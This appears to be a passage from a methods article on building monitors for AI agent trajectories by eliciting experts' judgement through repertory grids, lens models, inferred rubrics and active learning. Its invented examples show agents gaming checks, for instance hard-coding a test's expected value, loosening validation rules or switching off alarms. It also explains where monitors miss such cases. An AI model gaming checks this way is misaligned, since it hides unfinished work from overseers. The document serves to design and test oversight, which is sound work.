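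Researchers still use the method to develop sepsis training. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), they interviewed nurses to build realistic training scenarios and separately ran a Delphi study in which sepsis leaders agreed on what the training should contain. The same division would suit a monitoring project, with interviews to find possible indicators and a structured group process to choose which to adopt.

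### Card sorting and laddering

Artificial tasks, such as card sorts, are quicker. The interviewer writes a short description of each trajectory on a card and asks the expert to sort the cards into piles by one criterion. The expert names the criterion and the piles, then sorts the whole set again by a different criterion, until no new ones come to mind. Sorting 20 trajectories by how much the agent looked around before acting, and then by whether it could undo its changes, gives the developer two possible features and a value of each for every case. The cards can be on a screen, since *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition* (Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues) found no significant differences in the types of knowledge obtained from physical and computerised sorts. However, a short description contains only what its writer thought important. If the card leaves out the order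 in which the agent opened files, no expert will sort by it, so experts should be able to open the full trajectory.

In laddering, the interviewer starts with a vague term and asks questions that lead to something observable. Suppose the engineer has sorted some repairs into a pile called "shallow". The interviewer asks how one can tell that a repair is shallow, and the engineer replies that the agent starts changing things before it understands them. The interviewer then asks what that would look like in the log. The engineer answers that the first edit comes before the agent has read anything from the service that failed, which a programmer can check. The interviewer can also work upwards by asking why shallowness matters. The answers explain what the expert is trying to protect, which helps with writing a policy, but they are more likely to be theory than observation.

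In *Laddering*, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues describe the result of laddering as a hierarchy of concepts and report three experiments on the technique, one in metallic corrosion. Laddering also works well alongside other methods. In *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software*, Sherlock and Rugg (2003) combined it with having people comment on web pages as they used them, and found issues that either technique alone would probably have missed. Students and professional designers had more knowledge, with a richer structure, than members of the public, but they rarely referred explicitly to the design guidelines in the academic literature. A rubric compiled from published guidelines might therefore have left out much of what the designers used.

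### A repertory grid for six trajectories

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in the 1950s to study how people understand those around them. It rests on the idea that people find it easier to say how things differ than to define a quality in the abstract. The interviewer shows the expert three cases at a time and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The interviewer turns each answer into a scale, with what the two cases share at one end and how the third differs at the other, and the expert rates every case on it.

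Here are six invented trajectories, each of which ends with the agent reporting success:

- **A**, the backup repair: the agent opens the checking script first and edits only what the script reads.
- **B**, a slow report: the agent finds the slow query, speeds it up and times it before and after.
- **C**, a failing test: the agent opens the test and makes the function return the one value that the test expects.
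- **D**, a login bug: the agent opens the failing test to learn what should happen, repairs the function, runs the test and then logs in to try it.
- **E**, a full disk: the agent finds old log files, asks permission to delete them and sees the disk alarm clear.
- **F**, rejected data: the agent opens the validation rules and loosens them until the data goes through.

The interviewer starts with A, B and C. The engineer says that A and C went for the check, while B went for the fault. With B, D and F, the engineer says that B and D tried the thing out, while F just accepted the pass. With D, E and F, the answer is that E and F narrate everything they do, while D gets on with it. The engineer then rates all six from 1 to 5 on each contrast, and separately rates how strongly they would want to stop each one:

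| | Fault first (1) or check first (5) | Tried it out (1) or accepted the pass (5) | Gets on with it (1) or narrates (5) | Accept (1) or stop (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

To see which contrasts go with the verdict, the analyst adds up the absolute differences between the ratings in each column and those in the last. The total is 4 for "check first" (0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 1 + 0), 4 for "accepted the pass" (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 1) and 10 for "narrates". The choice of which end of a scale gets the 5 is arbitrary, so the analyst also reverses the ratings for "narrates" and gets 12. Both totals are high, so narration seems to have little to do with the verdict, although it may well affect how a reviewer feels about an agent.

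Most of the error in the two useful columns comes from one case each. D opened the test first, but for a good reason. E accepted the alarm as proof, but had dealt with the actual fault. If the analyst takes the lower of the two ratings for each trajectory, the total distance falls to 2, and only A, C and F score 4 or more. Those are the three that the engineer would stop. A little laddering then gives two candidate indicators:

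1. The agent opens the test, alarm or rule that will judge its work before it opens whatever is failing.
2. After its last change, the agent does nothing to confirm the result except run that same check.

A monitor could flag trajectories in which both are true. But six cases are easy to fit by chance. Suppose a contrast is unrelated to the verdict and happens to put three cases at each end. There are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six, and two of them separate the good trajectories from the bad ones perfectly (one for each direction of the scale). An expert who offers ten such contrasts will, on average, produce one perfect separation by luck. A real grid needs more cases, and the team should test the indicators on trajectories outside the grid before building the monitor.

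### Using exceptions and mistakes as prompts

Trajectories C and D are a useful pair because both agents opened the test first, but the engineer accepts only one trajectory. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose looking for such pairs deliberately. The interviewer takes a rule, finds a case where it works and one where it fails, and asks the expert what changed. In their example, a company tells staff to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. This works until a customer who wants a specific refund gets angrier each time staff express sympathy. The missing variable is what the customer needs. Once the company has identified it, an AI system can ask about it or pass the case to a person. If two cases differ in several relevant ways, the interviewer looks for closer pairs until only one difference is left.

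Li and Zhao offer this as a framework for others to test, and acknowledge that related ideas go back decades. They also point out that the method depends on people talking about cases where things went wrong, which people may stop doing if the company keeps a permanent record with their names on it.

Experts find a prototype's mistakes less embarrassing to discuss than their own. In the late 1980s, d'Agapeyeff reported in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that when a program got a new combination of facts wrong, an expert could respond by stating, "without apparent thought", a rule involving factors that had never come up before. D'Agapeyeff's company, Expertech, sold tools for building expert systems, and d'Agapeyeff concluded from its experience with some 2,000 sets of rules that elicitation was usually routine. Experts who had volunteered and worked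 from real problems said more than the interviewers could write down. In one early trial, 18 family doctors spent a weekend recording how they diagnosed four conditions and agreed on draft rules.

The advice about prototypes seems sound, even though the evidence was mostly anecdotal by d'Agapeyeff's own account. A bank's lending rules are also probably easier to state than what makes a trajectory look wrong. A team can build a crude monitor after the first few interviews and show the expert the monitor's worst mistakes. A correction such as "No, that one's fine, it was only reading the config" is more useful than most answers to interview questions.

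### Which techniques are worth the time

Few researchers have compared these techniques directly, and the main experiments are old. Their age matters less because the techniques have hardly changed. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) observed that most elicitation still relied on a small set of techniques, including protocol analysis, laddering and repertory grids, that had been fairly constant since the late 1980s.

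In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990), Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues compared a structured interview, protocol analysis (the study of think-aloud transcripts), a card sort and a laddered grid. They tested these four techniques with eight experts in each of two fields where the experts' task was to classify things. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, even though it was in common use.

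This is a reason to use think-aloud sessions sparingly, but a single unexpected cue, such as the order in which an agent opened two files, may be more useful to a monitor than 50 rules that the developer already knew. Sorting tasks may also have an advantage when the subject is classification, since the expert gives that kind of answer every day. The experiment did not include the critical decision method, so it doesn't show whether a long interview about one incident is worth the effort.

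A monitoring project should probably start with a card sort or a grid, which quickly gives the team a vocabulary, and then use laddering to break vague terms down into something observable. The team can then use the critical decision method on the few incidents where an expert caught something everyone else had missed. Experts' time is likely to limit how much of this the team can do. One data scientist told Park and colleagues that they could hardly get an hour a week from their experts. The team should also keep the experts' verdicts on real cases, because rules inferred from decisions have sometimes outperformed the rules experts gave in interviews.

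### Interviews with language models

These methods take a lot of the interviewer's and analyst's time, which is a reason to consider giving the work to a language model. A model can ask follow-up questions at any hour, use the same probes with every expert and extract candidate cues from the transcript. It could also read the whole trajectory before the interview, which a human interviewer may not have time to do.

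Language models can conduct interviews on a large scale. In December 2025 Anthropic described a tool that its model Claude had used to interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. The strongest comparison with human interviewers comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025), which reports an experiment in which about 70,000 job applicants had a first interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups, and applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers. But job interviews cover things people are ready to talk about, and it is harder to help someone notice a cue they didn't know they were using.

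*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a "structured onboarding" in which a professional helps define six qualities of good work in their practice, such as fidelity to the professional's own method and clear next steps. The system also turns examples of the professional's work into guidance for an AI assistant. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, an LLM judge gave the assistant an average score on these qualities of 0.717 when it could only look up the source material and 0.957 after onboarding. A higher score was to be expected, because the onboarding gave the assistant guidance based on the professional's method and the judge rewarded it for following that method. The pilot didn't compare the onboarding with a human-led interview or establish whether the six qualities captured what the professional cared about.

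To compare human and model interviewers fairly, the team would assign experts to one or the other at random, have them discuss the same trajectories, and count how many of the resulting indicators predict other experts' verdicts on new cases. Simply counting indicators would favour the model, which can always produce more. The team would also need to check the transcripts for leading questions. If an engineer says that the agent "got there too easily" and the model replies, "So you were concerned that it skipped the diagnostic steps?", the engineer may well agree, and the transcript will then contain a clear and plausible rule that came from the model.

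## Inferring experts' rules from their decisions

A team can also infer an expert's rule from their decisions instead of their explanations. It records the expert's decisions on a set of cases, measures the cues in each case and looks for a rule that predicts the decisions. But many rules can fit the same decisions, including some that the expert has never followed.

### Policy capturing and the lens model

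Psychologists call the simplest version policy capturing. Suppose the systems engineer rates 100 trajectories from 1 (accept) to 5 (stop). For each one, the team records three cues from the interviews: whether the agent opened the check before the fault, whether it accepted the check's pass without testing its work another way, and how much it narrated. A linear regression then finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues closest to the engineer's ratings. These weights are the engineer's captured policy. A large weight on the first cue and almost none on narration would support what the repertory grid suggested, with 100 cases instead of six.

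The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, also includes the truth. The fact that the expert cares about, such as whether the backup really works, is on one side, and the expert's judgement is on the other. The cues lie between them like a lens, and each cue has some relation to the truth and some relation to the judgement. If the team knows the truth for enough cases, it can fit one regression that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judgements from the same cues. The expert's accuracy then breaks down as follows:

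r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Every symbol is a correlation:

- **r_a** is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- **R_e** is the correlation between the truth and its best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the environment is.
- **R_s** is the correlation between the judgements and their best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how closely the expert sticks to a linear policy.
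- **G** is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the expert weights the cues roughly as the truth requires.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert uses something valid that the linear model lacks, such as a combination of cues or a cue that nobody measured.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

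The model of the expert's policy can itself be used to make judgements. It always applies the expert's weights in the same way, so its accuracy is G·R_e. With G = 0.9, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The regression was fitted without the true outcomes, so all the model's information about them came from the expert's ratings. The model is more accurate because it leaves out the expert's lapses, which can come from boredom or tiredness, for example.

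The judge does better than the model when C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²) is greater than G·R_e·(1−R_s). In this example, C would have to be above 0.126 / (0.714 × 0.6), or about 0.29.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were modeled on. This was surprising because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores. The models usually did better on new cases too, and those built from only 86 profiles did so in 72% of comparisons.

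The gains were small, though, and in one group of 181 patients the psychologists did better. The table compares that group and the full set with the invented example. The figures for Goldberg's data are averages over the 29 psychologists, and the equation gives the value of C at which judge and model would tie:

| | G | R_e | R_s | C | C for a tie | Judge | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
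| Invented example | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| All 861 patients | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Group of 181 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In the group of 181, the psychologists weighted the scores badly (G was only 0.24). Applying bad weights consistently gains little, so modest insight outside the linear policy was enough for them to outperform the linear model.

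Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical model. Modelling that average did not improve it, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. A team that collects several labels per case therefore has less accuracy to gain from modelling, though a model still saves the experts from reading every case. Neither averaging nor modelling removes a mistake that all the experts share. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44, so a team that can find out the correct answers should fit its model to them.

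Later reviews agree with Goldberg that models of judges tend to do better than the judges themselves. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 52 judgement tasks from 35 studies, in fields from medicine to weather forecasting. The models did better in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. The difference between novices and experts may be due to chance. The paper reports that an earlier review by Camerer also favoured the models, as did one by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that the gain varied widely between tasks.

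Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, had objected that such reviews did not correct for flaws in the original studies. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in a subset of the studies, the gain rose to 0.23. However, the corrected figure assumes perfect measurements, which no monitor has. So for experts, a gain in accuracy is possible but far from certain, and the better reason to build a model is that it can be applied to every trajectory.

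### When the expert's rule is not linear

The repertory grid suggested that the engineer stops a trajectory only when the agent went for the check first and also accepted its pass. A weighted sum can't fully express this rule. If the rule is exactly right, the engineer always follows it, and the four combinations of the two cues are equally common, the best linear model of the engineer's verdicts correlates with them at only 0.82. The lapse-prone judge in the earlier example had a similar R_s, but this engineer makes no mistakes and C is 1. Replacing the engineer with the model would therefore reduce accuracy from 1 to 0.82. Adding a third cue, "both of the above", would solve the problem.

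A team that rarely learns the truth can't calculate C, but it can use hidden repeats to check for this problem. If the engineer's first and second ratings of the same cases agree with each other much better than the model agrees with either, the model is probably missing a rule or a cue. The team should look for it before letting the model replace the engineer.

Finding the right cues tends to matter more than weighting them exactly. Equal weights often work well, as Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. But regression can only weight cues that someone has thought to measure.

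### Rules that a language model inferred from tutors' replies

A language model can read the cases themselves and propose rules in words, so nobody has to choose the cues first. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) compared these rules with rules from interviews. The cases were excerpts from real maths tutoring sessions with primary school children. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given instead. Another team had already interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their thinking in three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

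Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these excerpts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. One typical answer had eight steps, which included acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes using each set of rules in turn. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores:

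| Rules given to GPT-4o | Gain over no rules |
|---|---|
| From interviews with four experts | 0.470 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any excerpts | 0.432 |
| Inferred from 320 excerpts, in exactly three steps | 0.623 |
| Inferred from 320 excerpts, in any format | 0.716 |

The rules inferred without a fixed format beat the interview rules by 0.246 points. Forcing the inferred rules into three steps, to match the interview rules, lowered their quality by 0.093 points, and their remaining advantage could be due to chance. Without seeing any excerpts, GPT-4o did about as well as the interview rules, so much of what the experts said was probably common knowledge about teaching.

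The replies based on the inferred rules scored higher than those based on the interview rules, by 0.448 points for caring and 0.119 for sounding human. They also scored 0.170 higher for usefulness, but that gain could be due to chance. Cho and colleagues see the result as confirming Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But the interviewed experts did mention encouraging the pupil. Their framework lists it as one option among many, while the inferred rules make acknowledging effort a separate step near the start. So the difference may be partly one of emphasis and format.

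The inferred rules did about as well overall as generic advice from two college teaching websites. They scored higher on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, which is the best evidence that GPT-4o learned something specific about tutoring maths from the excerpts.

Another concern is that GPT-4o wrote the rules, followed them and scored the results. It rated the replies it wrote under the inferred rules 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies, which could mean that its replies were better or that it is biased toward its own style. Grok, a model from another company, gave similar scores. Two newer Claude models largely reproduced the findings when they did the whole experiment, but with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interview rules did better than the inferred rules. Eight people with tutoring experience also scored a sample of 40 replies. The rank correlation between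 their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness.

In a second experiment, people with no experience of maths tutoring read one set of rules and then wrote the replies themselves. Each group had about 90 people. The group that read the inferred rules came 0.517 points closer to the experts' scores than the group that read the interview rules. GPT-4o still did the scoring, but people wrote these replies, so the difference can't come from GPT-4o favouring its own prose. The clear gain was again in caring.

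### Learning a rubric from expert writing

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence that LLM judges can undervalue experts' work. They took well-written academic papers, removed a section from each, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals and preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Using a rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 devised the instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the replacements scored higher every time.

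The researchers then used the expert originals to improve those instructions. Each round had three steps:

1. A model followed the current instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge used the rubric to score the original and the replacement.
2. The researchers calculated the average gap, which is the expert's score minus the model's.
3. Another model read the instructions, the gap and the cases that had gone wrong, and rewrote the instructions to widen the gap. Its prompt asked it to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

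The first trial of this method used 13 papers, eight to improve the instructions and five to check the result. On those five, the gap rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76 in the fifth round. The early rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should contain, so they rewarded replacements that summarised the whole paper. The later ones rewarded choosing what to include, being concise and keeping to the section's purpose. These standards mostly concern what good writers leave out, so an interviewer might have struggled to elicit them.

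The method assumes that the expert's version is always better, and no expert compared the two. The optimised rubrics could therefore have been detecting human authorship instead of quality. To test this, the researchers applied the rubrics to papers of differing quality. The score gap between the human authors and GPT-5.6 was 1.39 for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. A rubric that detected only human authorship should have produced similar gaps for all three. The optimised rubrics also needed a capable judge. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, applied them to stories and Wikipedia articles, it still scored AI writing above human writing.

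Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B to write sections that scored well on the rubrics. The first round of training brought its score on the training rubrics to 11.0, on a scale where the human originals score 10. But on a second set of rubrics, which the researchers optimised against the newly trained model, it scored 7.0, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. The first rubrics had evidently captured only part of what the experts did well. Another round of training, on both sets, reversed this drop. In blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the final model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2.

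### Discovering criteria automatically

Other methods start from ratings or choices and search for criteria that predict them. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method close to policy capturing, except that a language model proposes the cues. The method first generates 17 candidate measures for the task, most of them single criteria or rubrics for an LLM judge. It adds candidates from a library of 48 existing measures and keeps the 30 that look most relevant. A regression then weights these by how well they predict the human ratings, and the best five go into a report that people can read.

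AutoMetrics' performance levelled off after about 80 ratings. On all five tasks, AutoMetrics with the stronger of two judge models agreed with human ratings better than every alternative tested. The agreement was still modest, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.38, so these criteria are better treated as suggestions for an expert than as a finished monitor.

HypotheSAEs finds candidate criteria with a sparse autoencoder instead of prompting a language model to propose them. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents each text by a few active features from a large set. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method in three steps: the autoencoder converts each text into feature values, a statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model compares texts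 where a feature is strong with texts where it is absent and describes the difference. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples of the method's findings: "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted that readers would engage with a news story, and "mentions issues related to food safety" predicted a low restaurant rating.

Inverse constitutional AI starts with pairs of outputs and a record of which output people preferred in each pair. A language model suggests principles that could explain these choices, and the method merges similar suggestions. An LLM judge then applies each principle to the pairs, and the method keeps a short list of the principles that best reproduce people's choices. The name comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and then use them to train a model.

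### Spurious correlates

All of these methods search for whatever predicts the expert's choices, which may be something the expert ignores. The match can be due to chance, for example in a repertory grid. The best of 30 unrelated criteria will typically correlate with 80 ratings at about 0.26, but testing that criterion on new ratings will usually show that the match was due to chance.

A criterion that only correlates with the expert's real reason is harder to catch. Suppose the engineer stops 50 of 100 trajectories. An older agent that always writes long summaries produced 40 of those 50, but only 10 of the 50 that the engineer accepted. The rest came from a newer agent that writes short summaries. The rule "stop trajectories with long summaries" then matches 80% of the verdicts, even if the engineer never reads the summaries. The rule would also hold for new trajectories from the same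 two agents, but it would fail for a third agent, and a reward model that used it would train agents to write shorter summaries.

The regression in AutoMetrics does little to prevent this. In its simplest form, it weights each criterion in proportion to that criterion's own correlation with the ratings, so a criterion that merely accompanies the real reason can get nearly as much weight as the reason itself. When Ryan and colleagues tried AutoMetrics on an airline assistant with runs from only 25 tasks, they warned that the measures would probably start to reflect quirks of those tasks. They advise having experts remove spurious measures that the automatic filter misses.

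Rubrics learned by comparing experts' writing with AI writing run a similar risk of rewarding differences between experts and models rather than quality. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* used sparse autoencoder features to find telltale signs of AI-written text. These signs were enough to build strong classifiers, though many of them may have nothing to do with quality.

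*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* proposes controlling for suspected confounders when selecting features. In the example, the team would record which agent produced each trajectory and keep only the criteria that still predict the verdict among trajectories from the same agent. Spangher and colleagues also check whether a criterion reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day the text was posted, and ask a language model whether the criterion is a plausible sign of quality.

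The most direct test of an inferred rule is to change one feature of a case and ask the expert again. The team could shorten only the summary in a trajectory that the engineer stopped, then mix the edited trajectory into the engineer's queue some weeks later. If the verdict stays the same across a dozen such edits, the monitor shouldn't use summary length. The team can also ask the engineer how much each inferred criterion matters.

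## Choosing which cases experts should label

Inferring rules from decisions requires many decisions, and the most useful ones for a monitor concern behaviour that rarely happens. Suppose agents weaken a check in one out of 1,000 trajectories. If the systems engineer labels 500 random trajectories, the expected number of bad ones is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of finding none. Collecting 50 bad examples this way would take about 50,000 labels. At five minutes each, that is more than 4,000 hours, nearly all spent on trajectories with nothing wrong.

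Active learning uses the current model to select which cases people label next, so that each label improves the model more. The team trains a rough monitor on a few labelled trajectories, then uses it to rank a large pool of unlabelled ones. Experts label the top-ranked batch, and the team retrains the monitor on their labels. The ranking, labelling and retraining repeat until the budget runs out or the monitor stops improving. Active learning methods differ mainly in how they rank the pool.

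### Uncertainty, disagreement and diversity

Uncertainty sampling picks the cases that the monitor is least sure about. If the monitor gives a probability *p* that a trajectory is bad, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.47 when it is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.99. Labelling a case near 0.5 should help to fix the boundary between good and bad, while labelling one at 0.99 usually confirms the monitor's prediction. But a case may also score 0.5 for unhelpful reasons, such as a log that breaks off halfway, so experts end up reading cases that resemble nothing else in the pool.

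Query by committee trains several monitors, for instance on different random subsets of the labels, and picks the cases on which they disagree. If two monitors both give one trajectory 0.5 but give another 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each trajectory, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. A common score for disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In bits, this is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first trajectory, which may be truly ambiguous, and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 for the second, where a label could resolve the disagreement.

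But the committee members all learn from the same labels, so they tend to miss the same problems. If no labelled trajectory shows an agent switching off an alarm, every member may score such trajectories at 0.01. Neither method will then select one for an expert to label, however many rounds the team runs.

Both methods can also fill a batch with near-duplicates. If 40 agents hit the same odd error in one week, their trajectories will get almost the same score, and a batch of 50 could contain all 40.

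Diversity sampling avoids this by ignoring the monitor's scores. It represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, with similar trajectories close together. It then groups the trajectories into clusters and takes one or two from each. A common version of core-set selection repeatedly picks the case furthest from everything already labelled. These methods can find the switched-off alarm. However, they use most of their labels on easy, harmless cases, and core-set selection tends to pick outliers too. They also depend on what the numbers represent. An honest backup repair and a dishonest one that differ only in the order of two file openings may have almost the same numbers.

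In practice, teams combine the methods. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts on online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, used clustering to choose its first 50 to 100 texts per language, when no useful model was available, and added uncertainty sampling later. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) describes a simple way to combine the two in one step, by shortlisting the cases with the highest entropy and then favouring those far from the rest of the shortlist.

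The gains over random selection vary a lot. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection ended at 61.9% accuracy, uncertainty sampling at 63.4%, and BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, at 64.6%. BADGE also needed fewer labels. It was at 60.5% halfway through, about where random selection stood after three-quarters of the labelling. In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) report that a method combining uncertainty with some random acceptance and rejection needed up to 80% fewer labels than random sampling. Their labels came from a large language model rather than from people, who tire of hard cases, so experts may not see savings on that scale.

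### Finding the first bad examples

Active learning suits moderately rare behaviour. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) explains that cases near the boundary between good and bad are more evenly split than the pool as a whole, so an algorithm that selects cases there finds more of the rare kind. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) simulated a search for defects in images and found that entropy-based and core-set selection typically beat random selection, even when defects were very scarce. The advantage shrank when the share of defects shifted strongly.

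When a behaviour is extremely rare, the team can spend its whole budget before finding a single example, a danger that *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) describes. A monitor trained without any bad trajectories has no meaningful decision boundary, so the team can't use it to pick borderline cases for labelling. The remedy is to have people search for examples directly, even if each search costs more than a label.

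The indicators from the interviews can help find bad examples to label. Suppose a pool of 100,000 trajectories contains 100 bad ones, and a crude filter looks for agents that opened the check first and then did nothing except rerun it. If the filter matches 60 of the bad trajectories and 540 harmless ones, labelling 500 of the matches should yield about 50 bad examples, 100 times as many as labelling 500 trajectories at random. Nine in ten matches are harmless, which would be a nuisance in a finished monitor but is fine for finding examples.

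Once the team has a few examples of a rare behaviour, it can label the cases that the new monitor scores highest for that behaviour, instead of the cases with the most uncertain scores. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) tested this with rare road signs. The researchers were surprised by how well it worked, because even the best candidates had very low estimated probabilities. The model ranked the candidates well even though its probability estimates were poor.

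Like the committee, search can miss some kinds of bad behaviour. The 40 bad trajectories that the filter missed may involve a different trick, which the monitor can't learn if experts label only the matches. The team should therefore keep part of every batch for diverse and random picks, even though most of those labels will seem unhelpful.

### Google's ads-safety study

Google's advertising team faced a similar shortage, since fewer than 1% of the ads it handles are clickbait. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how the team chose ads for its policy experts:

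1. A language model with no training on the task reads a definition of clickbait and labels a large set of ads. It misses many of the bad ones.
2. The team clusters the ads that the model called clickbait and, separately, those it called benign. Where a cluster of one kind overlaps a cluster of the other, the model is probably confused.
3. Within each overlap, the team finds the ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels, and sends these pairs to experts. If there are too many, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the space.
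4. The team splits the experts' labels at random into a set for further training and a set for evaluation. It retrains the model and starts again, stopping when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

It is sensible to show an expert two neighbouring cases with opposite labels. Either the model has mislabelled one of them, or a small difference between them matters, as with the two agents that both opened the test first. Drawing pairs from many overlaps also keeps the batch varied.

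The team compared this with ordinary crowd labelling on an easier and a harder task, using two small Gemini models with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. Crowd workers supplied about 100,000 labels per task, around 95% of them benign. The experts supplied about 450 training labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts came out as follows:

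| Model and task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Smaller model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Larger model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Larger model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model did much better with a few hundred labels than with 100,000. The smaller model gained essentially nothing, perhaps because it couldn't represent the policy regardless of its labels. Even the best result fell well short of the experts' agreement with each other, and every model had stopped improving by then.

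The experiment changed both who labelled the ads and which ads they labelled. The crowd workers' labels were poor, agreeing with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so some of the gain surely came from better labels. Krause and Chang say that experts need to agree at a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, although 0.78 was enough on the harder task. Having experts label a few hundred ads chosen in a simpler way would have shown how much the selection method added.

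### Why the test cases need a separate sample

The evaluation ads came from the same selected pairs as the training ads. About 40% of them were bad, compared with under 1% in real traffic, and nearly all were selected to be confusing. The kappas therefore measure how well the models handle hard cases, and are a poor guide to how many false alarms the models would raise on ordinary ads.

The selection also makes the comparison less fair. The expert-trained models' training data and the test set both consisted of borderline pairs, whereas the crowd-trained models were trained on a much broader mix. The test also excluded any ad that the starting model had confidently labelled benign along with all its neighbours, so the kappas would have been the same however many such ads there were.

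Any actively chosen set has this problem because it is no longer an independent random sample of the pool, as *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification* (2021) notes. A team should set aside a random sample before the first round of active learning and never train on it. For rare behaviour, that sample has to be large and will be dull to label, but it can contain failures that the monitor classifies as normal with high confidence.

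### Asking for more than a label

A verdict on a 200-step trajectory doesn't show which steps mattered. The engineer can add that detail with little extra effort while the trajectory is still fresh in their mind.

The simplest extra question to ask is where the problem lies. If the engineer marks the two steps that prompted the verdict, that rules out the other 198 as candidates. Park and colleagues built Ziva, a tool with five ways to justify a label. People can change a text until its label flips, pick out the words that support the label, cut the text down to what matters, or justify the label with broader concepts in either of two formats. When people tried these on restaurant reviews, they felt most successful picking out words but also found it more stressful.

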